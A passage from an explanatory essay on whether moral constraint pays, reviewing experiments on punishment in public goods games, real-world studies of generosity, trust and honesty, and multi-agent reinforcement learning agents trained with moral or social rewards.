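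In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63. Higher contributions alone should have raised earnings by about 0.07, so punishment seems to have cost roughly 15% of what the groups could have gained by cooperating. In the second wave, earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. The effect differed greatly between settings. In the second wave, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another.

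Whether players could communicate was more than three times as important as any other feature in predicting the effect of punishment. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could talk, which qualifies the result of the 50-round games. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that people who can talk may agree on what they expect of each other and on whom to punish, which would prevent arbitrary or excessive penalties. Many researchers had studied how much a punishment takes from its target relative to what the punisher pays, but this ratio had almost no predictive value.

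These groups were already contributing nearly three-quarters of their money without punishment, so they had less to gain from it than a group that has stopped cooperating. Even so, the results should make anyone cautious about recommending punishment on instinct. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the second wave. Each group's average forecast was barely better than assuming the same result everywhere, and no individual beat a fairly simple statistical model.

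### When people punish cooperators

People who have the option to punish do not necessarily use it on free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same ten-round game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in nine of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
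| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Before penalties, a player's average earnings in this game are 20 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. When players could punish each other, these earnings rose in Boston from 25.6 to 30.8 tokens, a gain large enough to cover a good deal of punishment. In Athens they fell from 23.8 to 23.4 even before subtracting the losses from punishment, so people there were clearly worse off. Across all 16 cities, the option to punish raised contributions in 11 and made no significant difference in the other five.

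Students in every city punished people who gave less than they did, to a broadly similar extent. The cities differed much more in how often students punished people who had given as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment, and contributions were much lower in cities with more of it. It also weakened the effect of punishing free riders, perhaps because people who expect to be punished for giving have little reason to give.

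Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Players didn't know who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was a high contributor and punish high contributors in the next round. People who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next. Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives, including a wish to come out ahead, a dislike of anyone who stands out, and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

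Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries with a weaker rule of law and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. These are correlations across a small number of countries, and the participants were all undergraduates, so the results don't establish causation. But they raise doubts about Arrow's suggestion that norms compensate for the limits of markets, and about the broader hope that norms can replace weak courts. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions and formal law work better together than as substitutes.

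### Shared pastures and forests

Outside the laboratory, communities have managed some shared resources for centuries without privatising them or handing them to the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and identified eight design principles that the lasting ones tended to share. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and users had a say in changing them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties began small and grew with repeated or serious breaches. Users could settle disputes cheaply, governments let them organise, and large systems were built from smaller ones.

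Under a 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The official who enforced the rule kept half of each fine, so he had a selfish reason to punish violators, whereas players in Fehr and Gächter's game punished others at their own expense. Light penalties for a first breach make sense because some breaches are mistakes.

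Users who make their own rules have to talk to each other, so Ostrom's cases fit the finding that whether punishment helps depends on communication. The cases don't isolate the effect of any one principle, because communities that write good rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

In a 2010 study, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld used a public goods game to identify conditional cooperators in 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia, and compared the results with the number of healthy young trees in each group's forest. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more such trees, and their members spent more time on patrol to catch people who broke the rules. This is evidence that choices in these artificial games are related to conduct with real consequences. The causation could run partly the other way, though, since people whose neighbours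 have looked after a forest for years have good reason to expect cooperation from others.

### When a fine replaces a moral reason

A fine adds a selfish reason to keep a rule, but it can also undermine the moral reason. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found this in *A Fine is a Price*, a study of private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to stay behind when they didn't. The researchers counted late arrivals at ten centres for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. The centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later. The averages below come from the published figures for each centre.

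| Late arrivals per centre per week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. With about 34 children per centre, the share of late pick-ups rose from roughly 5% to 10%, so most parents were still on time.

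In the popular interpretation, the fine displaced a moral motive. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, a chapter of an economics textbook, suggests that parents had felt a responsibility to the staff, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. In Bicchieri's terms, the fine may have changed parents' normative expectations, because they could take a price to mean that nobody minded lateness as long as they paid.

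Gneezy and Rustichini put forward another explanation that doesn't involve morality. The contract with parents did not mention what would happen if they were late, so a parent might have feared that the centre would eventually expel the child. Suppose an extra half-hour is worth 30 shekels to him, and he thinks each late arrival carries a 5% chance of a consequence that would cost him 1,000. The expected cost is 50, so he comes on time. When the centre introduces the fine, he concludes that the worst he faces is 10 shekels, so he starts coming late. He continues after the fine ends because he has learned that the centre is lenient. A wholly selfish parent would do the same, so we can't tell from the experiment alone whether anyone's conscience was involved.

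The data have also been disputed. Rubinstein (2005), in *Discussion of 'BEHAVIORAL ECONOMICS'*, criticised the study and the economists who had publicised it. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, he complained that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy and that he was not allowed to speak to the teachers.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, reported on another ten centres, whose managers had agreed to take Rubinstein's calls. Late arrivals again rose when the fine was introduced and did not fall when it ended. This time the researchers had records for each family, and the increase was largest among families who had often been late before the fine. That seems to fit the information explanation better than the moral one, since the parents with the strongest sense of obligation were presumably the punctual ones. The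 report is only a few pages long, and it is not an independent replication because it comes from the original researchers.

Other methods give different results. Survey respondents who imagined being parents at such a centre said that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. They gave similar answers about declaring income for tax. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than what they do, but these answers still count against a general rule that fines backfire. Teixeira (2024), in *Fines vs. Fees*, gave people a chance to take money from someone else and varied how they paid a penalty of the same size. A fee paid before taking the money reduced the amount taken, while a fine imposed afterwards had no significant effect overall. If a price simply gave people permission, one would expect the fee to reduce taking less than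 the fine did.

Small penalties can clearly fail, and may sometimes cause harm that continues after they are removed. How often the cause is a weakened moral motive is uncertain. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that a large enough fine would have stopped parents from coming late.

### Harmful and pointless norms

Punishment can sustain a rule whether or not the rule does any good. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued this in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". In their model, people punish those who break a rule and also those who fail to punish. If being punished is worse than obeying, nobody gains by disobeying alone, and once everyone obeys, the burden of punishing others is small.

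The public goods game shows why a penalty can enforce a rule regardless of its content. The threat of a 13-token penalty is enough to make a player contribute all her tokens, and would also be enough to make her burn 12 of them. Each player ends up with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, but 8 if everyone burns 12. In both cases, a player weighs the cost of obeying against the penalty and ignores the benefit to the group.

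The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* notes that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. In Bicchieri's account, such norms can last because normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people approve of, may be wrong. In a village of a hundred families, seventy might privately resent paying for lavish funerals while each supposes that most of the others approve, and every lavish funeral then reinforces that mistaken belief. Fines would only entrench a norm like this, whereas a frank conversation or a secret ballot might end it.

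Other norms benefit those who keep them at the expense of outsiders. Fehr and Gächter mention workers on piece rates who punished colleagues for breaking the group's production quotas. They also describe British mining communities that, in 1984, expelled strike-breakers from football teams and bands and made them sing alone in chapel. Whether such norms do good overall depends on how they affect employers, customers and people pressured to conform, as well as the group.

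If punishment can support any rule, something else must explain why so many norms are cooperative. One possibility is that people face dilemmas alongside coordination problems. Suppose two villagers play the standard prisoner's dilemma and then each decide whether to bring goods to market. If both come, each gets 4 points. Anyone who stays home gets 1, and anyone who comes alone gets nothing. If the villagers treat the two games separately, they both defect, then meet at the market, and each earns 5 points in total.

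Now suppose their custom is to meet at the market only if both have cooperated. Cooperating brings 3 and then 4, for a total of 7. Cheating brings 5 and then 1, for a total of 6, so even a selfish villager cooperates. The victim of a cheat loses nothing by punishing him, because she expects him to stay at home and would get nothing by going to market alone. Villages with this custom also earn more than villages without it, so it may spread if people imitate successful neighbours. The custom is vulnerable to forgiveness, because after a breach both villagers would do better if they agreed to meet at the market anyway.

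Coordination can also sustain a pointless rule. If villagers met only those who had first burned goods worth 2 points, each would end up with 3 points instead of 5, and anyone who was alone in refusing to burn goods would get 2.

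## Whether cooperative people and trusting societies do better in ordinary life

In ordinary life, unlike in an experiment, nobody decides how much people gain by cheating, and a person's honesty or generosity can affect their pay and friendships for decades. If the individual claim holds there, cooperative people should do better than the selfish people around them. If the collective claim holds, people should do better in societies where most others keep the rules.

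Researchers have studied whether cooperative people and trusting societies do better, but they have seldom measured moral constraint itself. Most have measured generosity, which is a social preference, or trust, which is a belief about how other people behave. Neither implies moral constraint, since a con artist may give to charity and believe that most people are honest.

### Generosity, income and happiness

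*Generosity Pays* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2018) found that selfish people tended to earn less and have fewer children. Pacific Standard's *Altruists Make More Money and Have More Kids* describes the study's four data sets. In Britain, income and number of children rose more between 2010 and 2016 among people who gave more to charity and spent more time volunteering in 2010. In a similar American study covering 14 years, the most altruistic quarter had the highest incomes and the most children. In the other two data sets, one American and one European, moderately generous people had the highest incomes. The researchers suggest that very altruistic people may be content with low-paid jobs in which they can help others.

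Higher income can also cause generosity, because someone on $100,000 can spare $1,000 more easily than someone on $20,000. Measuring generosity first and income later, as the British study did, reduces this problem but leaves others. A medical student who expects to earn well may already give more freely than other students. Religious people may give more and also have larger families, without one causing the other. Eriksson thought it plausible that unselfish people do better because they build stronger social relations, but he told PsyPost in *Study finds selfish people have fewer children and earn less money* that his data could not test this.

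The results count against the belief, common among the people Eriksson and his co-authors surveyed, that selfish people earn more. They are weaker evidence that a given person would earn more by becoming generous. They also don't show the effects of moral constraint, because donors choose when and how much to give, and nobody in these data sets had to follow a rule when doing so left them worse off.

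Cause and effect are easier to test for happiness, because researchers can assign people at random to give. In 2008, Elizabeth Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton gave 46 people $5 or $20 to spend that day, and told some to spend it on themselves and others to spend it on somebody else. Those who spent it on somebody else were happier that evening, whichever sum they had received.

With so few people, the result could easily have been a fluke. In 2020, Aknin and other researchers published much larger replications, with hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. In the first, 712 students bought something either for themselves or for a stranger in need, and the givers again reported feeling happier. In the second, 1,950 adults recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else, and the two groups were equally happy. The researchers suspected that people had not engaged with the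 task, so they revised it and repeated it with 5,199 people. This time those who recalled spending on others were happier, but only slightly.

Giving therefore seems to improve people's mood, at least briefly and by their own account. That benefits the giver, but it is also a selfish reason to give, so these experiments have little bearing on moral constraint.

### Selfishness and power at work

Power at work is a better test of the claim about individuals than mood, because colleagues compete for it and one might expect selfish people to win. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative)*, measured the personalities of American undergraduates and business students and, about 14 years later, how much power they had in their organisations. Psychologists call people "disagreeable" if they tend to be quarrelsome and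 callous, and to deceive others for their own gain.

In the first of two studies, 457 people reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. In the second, which had 214 other participants, co-workers also rated the participants. The table shows how much more power, in standard deviations, was associated with a personality score one standard deviation higher. The ranges are confidence intervals.

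| | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.25 (0.16 to 0.34) |
| Second study | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.15) | 0.24 (0.11 to 0.37) |

If power follows a bell curve, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average would typically be at about the 60th percentile for power. Someone equally far above average in disagreeableness would be at about the 52nd in the first study and the 51st in the second. The uncertainty intervals include a small advantage, up to roughly the 56th percentile, and a small disadvantage. Comparing very disagreeable people with moderately disagreeable ones also revealed no ideal level of disagreeableness. The results were much the same for men and women, and in combative and peaceful organisations.

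The second study suggests why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, and people who intimidated others had somewhat more power (a correlation of 0.21). But disagreeable people were also less helpful and considerate, and those qualities were more strongly correlated with power (0.36). The two effects roughly cancelled out. Extraverts intimidated others more but were also more helpful and considerate, and they were more inclined to build alliances with influential people, which had the strongest correlation with power (0.49).

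Anderson and colleagues measured personality before the participants' careers began, so power cannot have caused the initial differences in personality. The link between considerate behaviour and power is less certain because they measured both at the same time. Power could have led to more considerate behaviour, since a manager can do more favours than a trainee. The participants also supplied the names of the co-workers who rated them, which may have biased the ratings.

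Who was missing from the sample also matters. In the first study, about a third of the people who could be contacted replied, although their personalities had not differed from those of the people who didn't. Anderson and colleagues then left out anyone in an organisation with fewer than five employees. This would have excluded any bully who worked alone, whether he had been sacked by every employer or had prospered on his own.

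Among these graduates of selective universities, neither selfishness nor agreeableness brought a detectable gain in power. This offers some reassurance to people who fear that decency will ruin their careers, but it doesn't show that moral constraints leave individuals better off. Agreeableness is also different from moral constraint, since an agreeable person might still break a promise to avoid an awkward conversation.

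### How much trust is best for the person who trusts

A trusting person gains when others are honest and loses when they aren't. *The Right Amount of Trust*, a working paper by Butler, Giuliano and Guiso (2009, revised 2014), models this trade-off. In the model, an investor decides how much money to hand to a partner, who may return an agreed share of the proceeds or disappear with everything.

Suppose you have $100, and an honest partner who receives *S* dollars gives you back 20√*S*. 70% of partners are honest. You invest the amount that would earn you the most if your estimate of the percentage of honest partners were right.

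| Share of partners you believe are honest | You invest | You end up with, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 |
| 20% | $4 | $124 |
| 70% | $49 | $149 |
| 100% | $100 | $140 |

People do best when they judge accurately how trustworthy others are. Someone who trusts too little misses profitable deals, while someone who trusts everybody makes those deals but loses too much to cheats.

Butler and colleagues tested whether incomes follow this pattern, using 102,298 responses from 32 mostly European countries between 2002 and 2011. Respondents rated how far most people can be trusted on a scale from 0 to 10. Household income peaked at a trust level of 7. It was 7.3% lower at 10 and about 14% lower near the bottom of the scale, a gap as large as the one associated with a college degree in the same data. These comparisons account for differences between countries and in age, sex, education,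 father's education and employment, among other things.

Income might have dropped at the highest level of trust only because a few unusual people answer 10 to survey questions, so Butler and colleagues looked at Sweden, where that answer is common. Among 38,991 responses there, income peaked at a trust level of 9 and was about 7.7% lower at 10. Income also peaked at a higher level of trust in more trusting countries than in less trusting ones, as we would expect if people in the more trusting countries are more honest.

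Income may rise with trust partly because prosperous people meet fewer cheats and so come to trust more. But that cannot easily explain why income falls again among the most trusting. The survey also asked respondents whether anyone, such as a bank, shop or tradesman, had cheated them in the past five years. Being cheated makes people less trusting, which could hide any tendency of trusting people to be cheated more often. After using a statistical method to separate the two effects, Butler and colleagues found that trusting people were cheated more often.

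One of the study's minor results may matter more than the hump for the claim that moral constraint benefits individuals. In the main comparison, Butler and colleagues also included survey measures of people's own trustworthiness and altruism. More trustworthy people had higher incomes, while altruism was not significantly related to income. This gives the claim some support, because trustworthiness is much closer to moral constraint than altruism is. But dishonest people may deny their dishonesty in a survey, so successful cheats could be counted as trustworthy people with high incomes. People with comfortable incomes may also have less reason to cheat.

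The model illustrates the claim about societies more directly. If everyone's beliefs are accurate, raising the share of honest partners from 70% to 90% raises an investor's average result from $149 to $181. Each honest partner helps make it worthwhile for strangers to invest. But a partner who disappears with the money still does better than one who returns the investor's share, just as a player does better by defecting against a cooperator than by cooperating.

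### Trusting societies and economic growth

Arrow suggested that a lack of mutual confidence could explain much of the world's economic backwardness. Knack and Keefer (1997), in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?*, tested a similar idea using survey answers about trust and civic norms in 29 market economies. They found evidence that both matter for economic performance, but no link between performance and membership of clubs and other formal groups.

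They also found that trust and civic norms were stronger in countries that were richer, more equal and better educated, and whose institutions restrained the people in power. This makes the link with growth hard to interpret. Reliable courts could make a country rich and also make its people trustworthy, because cheats would expect to be caught. Trust and prosperity would then be correlated even if trust contributed nothing to growth.

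Algan and Cahuc (2010), in *Inherited Trust and Growth*, tried to get round this problem by comparing each country with itself at different times. Their basic equation is

income = *b* × trust + *c* × other changing conditions + a constant for the country + a constant for the period + error.

A country's constant covers everything about it that stays the same, such as its geography or the origins of its legal system. Subtracting the early period's equation from the late period's removes the constant, so *b* depends on whether incomes grew more in countries where trust grew more.

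International surveys of trust go back only to the 1980s, so Algan and Cahuc estimated earlier levels from the descendants of emigrants. Children tend to resemble their parents in how much they trust others. If Americans whose families left Italy before 1950 are less trusting, relative to Americans of German descent, than those whose families left later, then trust in Italy has probably risen relative to trust in Germany. Algan and Cahuc used interviews with Americans from 1977 onwards to estimate the trust inherited from 24 places of origin, and compared changes in that trust with changes in income per head between the late 1930s and the early 2000s.

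They found that changes in inherited trust explained a substantial part of the changes in income, even after allowing for earlier prosperity and changes in political institutions. Inherited trust accounted for most of the income gap between Sweden and other developed countries. Poorer countries lagged mainly because of their earlier poverty and unchanging features, although trust mattered there too.

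Evidence from emigrants' trust is better than a single snapshot of many countries, because present-day prosperity cannot have raised the trust of people who emigrated decades earlier. But the method is valid only if, after accounting for other conditions, past trust affects present income solely through present trust. A civil war might violate this condition by making emigrants distrustful and also damaging the economy for two generations. Emigrants may also differ from those who stay, and the differences may depend on whether they left during a famine or for better jobs.

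The data are also sparse. With 24 places and two periods, the main comparison has at most 48 data points. The earlier period relies on children of immigrants born before 1910. They were at least 67 when the survey first asked about ancestry, so anyone who had died by then is missing. A published comment, also titled *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2012), objects that most of the 1935 estimates rest on tiny samples, though it does not dispute the link with growth. Algan and Cahuc required more than 15 respondents for each place of origin. With the minimum of 16, if 40% say that most people can be trusted, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way, wider than many differences between countries.

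Both studies bear on the collective claim, but they measure trust more than conduct, so they support it only if people trust each other because others mostly behave well. That is a reasonable assumption over several generations, since people tend to notice when they are repeatedly cheated. But the collective claim is that everyone gains, and a country's income per head, being an average, can rise while some people get poorer.

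### Honesty when nobody can check

In a 2016 study, Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz measured honesty, which is closer to moral constraint. They asked 2,568 young people in 23 countries to roll a die in private and report the first roll. Reports of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. Nobody could tell whether a particular person had lied, but a dishonest group would report too many high-paying numbers. An entirely honest group would average 2.5 units per person. The average would be about 3.5 if everyone reported the better of two rolls, and 5 if everyone claimed a five.

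People lied more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and electoral fraud. Gächter and Schulz used measures of these violations from 2003, when the participants were too young to have taken part in them, so the participants' own dishonesty did not cause the corruption. More likely, growing up where many people break the rules makes people more willing to bend them, or some older feature of the society produced both the rule-breaking and the lying. This result, like the finding that antisocial punishment was worst where the rule of law was weak, makes it harder to credit private morality alone with a country's success.

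Researchers can use lost wallets to test people's honesty without their knowing they are in a study. In 2019, Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd reported an experiment with more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. A research assistant took each wallet to the front desk of a bank, hotel or other institution, said he had found it outside, and left it with an employee. The wallet was transparent and showed the owner's email address.

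About 40% of employees contacted the owner when the wallet contained no money, and 51% did so when it contained about $13. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried about $94, the figure rose to 72%. A purely selfish employee would be more tempted by the larger sum. Employees were also more likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained a key, which was useless to them but valuable to the owner, so concern for the owner was part of the reason. The researchers concluded that keeping more money feels more like theft and that people also dislike seeing themselves as thieves, a motive that resembles a moral constraint.

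The employees may still have worried about their jobs, although the researchers found little evidence that cameras or onlookers made a difference. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. When other researchers repeated the experiment in China and went back to ask for the wallets, they found that far more employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner than had sent an email. A low email rate may therefore reflect local habits as well as dishonesty.

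The experiment did not follow the employees afterwards, so it cannot show whether honest people prosper, but an example can show who benefits from honesty. Suppose a wallet contains $13 in cash, along with cards and keys that would cost the owner $50 to replace, and returning it takes $5 worth of effort. A finder who returns it is $18 worse off than one who keeps the cash, while the owner is $63 better off. If people find wallets as often as they lose them, and everyone returns them, each person ends up $45 better off for every wallet they lose. A finder still has no selfish reason to return a wallet if nobody would ever know, unless other people can notice and reward the habit of keeping such rules, as Frank thought.

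The *World Happiness Report* for 2025 found that lost wallets were returned about twice as often as people expected, and that people who expected to get a lost wallet back tended to be happier. The link with happiness may exist only because happy people take a rosier view of their neighbours. Butler and colleagues also estimate that trust is usually below the level that would maximise income. In a country where the average person's trust is 5 out of 10, they put that level at 6.7, so people who trust too little would earn more if they expected somewhat more of strangers.

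## Training agents with moral or social rewards

Researchers who train software agents write the agents' goals themselves, so they can give one agent a selfish goal and an otherwise identical agent a moral one, and compare what each earns. Studies of ordinary life can seldom separate people's moral constraints from everything else about them in this way.

### How selfish learners come to defect

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour to a number called the reward. In a simple version called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation. After acting, it updates the estimate:

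new estimate = old estimate + *s* × (reward + δ × value of the best next action − old estimate).

The step size *s* sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and δ is the weight on the future, as before. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random.

Suppose two learners with selfish rewards play the standard prisoner's dilemma, and both choose at random at first. Depending on the other's choice, cooperating earns a learner 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and defecting earns 5 or 1, an average of 3. Both therefore start to defect more. Once both defect nearly all the time, cooperating earns about 0 and defecting about 1, so further experience reinforces defection.

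Learners that remember the last round could in principle discover tit for tat. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave their learners this memory and a δ of 0.9. With their payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, tit for tat can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. But after 10,000 rounds, the selfish learners had settled on permanent defection.

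Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperating in real dilemmas usually means making many choices over time, rather than a single choice to cooperate or defect. They trained agents in simple video games, which they called sequential social dilemmas. In one, two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that briefly removed the other from play. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce.

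One response was to build reciprocity into the agents. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) describes agents that begin by cooperating, try to avoid being exploited, and try to return to cooperation afterwards. Other researchers have changed the reward instead.

### Writing morality into the reward

In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learners an aversion to inequality, using a formula from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's work on people. With two players, an agent that earns *x* while its partner earns *y* receives

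*x* − α × (the amount by which it is behind) − β × (the amount by which it is ahead).

In larger groups, the formula averages these gaps over the other agents. In the video games, it compares running totals in which older rewards count for less, because rewards at a single moment are a poor measure of who is ahead.

Tennant and colleagues based their agents' rewards on moral philosophy. The "utilitarian" agent receives *x* + *y*, the pair's total payoff. Two other agents each represent a single virtue. The equality agent receives 1 − |*x* − *y*|/(*x* + *y*), and the kindness agent receives 5 whenever it cooperates. The "deontological" agent, named after ethical theories based on duty, loses 5 if it defects against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise receives nothing.

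The table works these out for the standard prisoner's dilemma, with α and β both at 0.5.

| Reward | Both cooperate | Only the learner cooperates | Only the learner defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Inequity-averse | 3 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Equality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kindness | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule, if the partner last cooperated | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
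| Rule, if the partner last defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilitarian reward makes cooperation better than defection whatever the partner does. Inequity aversion favours cooperation only when the partner cooperates and β is at least 0.4, which turns the game into a stag hunt. The equality reward is as high for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation.

The inequity-averse, utilitarian and equality rewards depend on the resulting payoffs, so they are social preferences. The kindness reward and the rule are closer to moral constraints because they depend on what the agent does.

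### What moral agents earn against selfish ones

In a 2023 study, Tennant and colleagues paired every type of agent with every other, 100 times each. By the end of training, the utilitarian, kind and rule-following agents never defected. They each earned 3 points a round when paired with one another, but 1 point against a selfish learner, which earned 4. Two selfish learners earned 2 points each.

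Suppose you and I each train an agent to play for us, and each of us cares only about what our own agent earns. We get 3 each if we both choose the utilitarian reward and 2 each if we both choose the selfish one. But I do better with the selfish reward whichever you choose. I get 4 instead of 3 if you choose the utilitarian reward, and 2 instead of 1 if you choose the selfish one. So we face a prisoner's dilemma as designers, even though our agents no longer do. The collective claim holds in this case, but the individual claim fails.

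The rule-following agent's losses come from how the program breaks ties, not from the rule, which permits defecting against a defector. All estimates start at zero, and by the update formula both actions keep a value of exactly zero whenever the partner has just defected. If the program had broken these ties in favour of defection, the agent could have kept the rule perfectly and earned 2 a round against a selfish learner instead of 1. But two such agents could have got stuck defecting against each other.

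The equality agents did worse than the other moral types. They ended up defecting against each other in half the runs, and they cheated the other moral agents in 15–20% of runs. With longer training they slowly learned to cooperate.

Selfish learners were less of a threat in games with a weaker temptation to defect. In a stag hunt, they reached mutual cooperation with most types of moral partner in over 55% of runs. In the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst result for both players, they did so in over 40% of runs, but exploited the moral partner in most of the other runs.

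### Mixed populations and the choice of partner

In Gauthier's argument, constrained people gain because they cooperate only with one another. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) gave learning agents a similar opportunity by letting them choose their partners. Each population had 16 agents of nine types: one selfish type, four with prosocial rewards like those above, and four with the opposite rewards, such as a bonus for every defection. One type had eight agents, and the others had one each. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw what the others had last done, chose a partner, and played one round.

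When most agents were utilitarian or kind, about 70% of the population cooperated by the end. That is close to the share of agents with prosocial rewards, 11 in 16, so they seem to have led few of the others to cooperate. Late in training, a selfish agent cooperated only about 10% of the time among utilitarians but about 40% of the time among equality agents, perhaps because equality agents also cooperated only about 40% of the time and were harder to exploit.

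Prosocial agents generally earned less than selfish and antisocial ones, and the rule-followers earned least of all. When rule-followers were in the majority, they tended to choose partners that always defected, because they could lose reward only by cheating a cooperator. Many antisocial agents learned to seek out the rule-followers and exploit them.

Gauthier's constrained maximiser would have used the same information to find other cooperators, because she still wants the gains from cooperation. The rule-followers' reward left those gains out, so they had no reason to look for good partners. An earlier experiment by Nicolas Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi supports this explanation. Even purely selfish learners came to cooperate when they could choose partners, because cooperators attracted more partners. Partner choice can therefore make cooperation worthwhile, but only for agents whose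 goals include their own gains.

Agents can also easily abuse a record of a single move. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) observe that an antisocial agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a partner and then cheat it.

### Learning to punish

Dasgupta and Musolesi let learning agents give up some of their own reward to punish others. In one version, agents punished their own partners, and in another they punished agents that had dealt with someone else. Agents could also misuse punishment by punishing cooperators.

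Cooperation rose when agents punished their own partners, and rose more when they could also choose partners by reputation. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than punishing one's own partner, and combining the two led to the most. But populations that punished only their own partners earned significantly more in total, so, as in the experiments with people, the most cooperative arrangement did not leave the group best off.

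Agents can also learn what to punish. In a 2023 paper, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues made every act of punishment public. Each agent trained a classifier on these acts to predict which behaviour the group disapproved of, and received extra reward for punishing in line with the group. Shared norms emerged without any agent seeing another's reward. The method is flexible because the designer rewards conformity but leaves the norm itself to the group. However, Boyd and Richerson's model showed that punishment can sustain a useless rule as firmly as a useful one, so Vinitsky and colleagues studied when the learned norms helped the group.

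### Judging others by one's own rewards

Agents with social preferences usually need to know what other agents earn. A programmer can supply this information in a simulation, but rival manufacturers of self-driving cars have no reason to share their cars' objectives with each other. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes the need to know others' earnings.

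Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then applies the same model to another agent's observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in the other's place. These estimates replace the true rewards in a social preference such as inequity aversion, or a simple benevolence that adds a multiple of the others' average outcome to the agent's own.

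The estimates can enter the learning process through a social term added to the agent's reward. Another method keeps the reward unchanged but adjusts how strongly each action is reinforced, giving it more credit when the others do better than expected. Comparing oneself with others worked only as part of the reward, while benevolence mostly worked better as a change to the reinforcement.

The clearest results come from Clean Up, a game in which five agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in a river and stops apples from growing, but agents earn nothing for cleaning it up. The table gives average returns per episode for the whole group and for its poorest agent.

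| Agents in the group | Group's return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, told others' rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimating them | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, told others' rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimating them | 1,353 | 252 |

In the last group, the poorest agent earned about as much as all five selfish agents put together. Since everyone gained, this strongly supports the collective claim. Each agent also did about a fifth of the cleaning. The benevolent agents that knew the true rewards produced more apples but split into eaters and cleaners, with two agents doing 96% of the cleaning. The poorest of them got nothing, so the higher total did not mean that everyone was better off.

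The inequity-averse agents in the last row also had a look-ahead, which credits others with what they can expect to earn soon. Without it, an agent that is cleaning looks poor even though apples are about to grow for it, so an agent averse to being ahead stops eating. Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled the group's return, which implies a return of about 680 without it. That is less than the 964 earned by agents that knew the true rewards and had no look-ahead, so the results don't show that agents do better knowing less.

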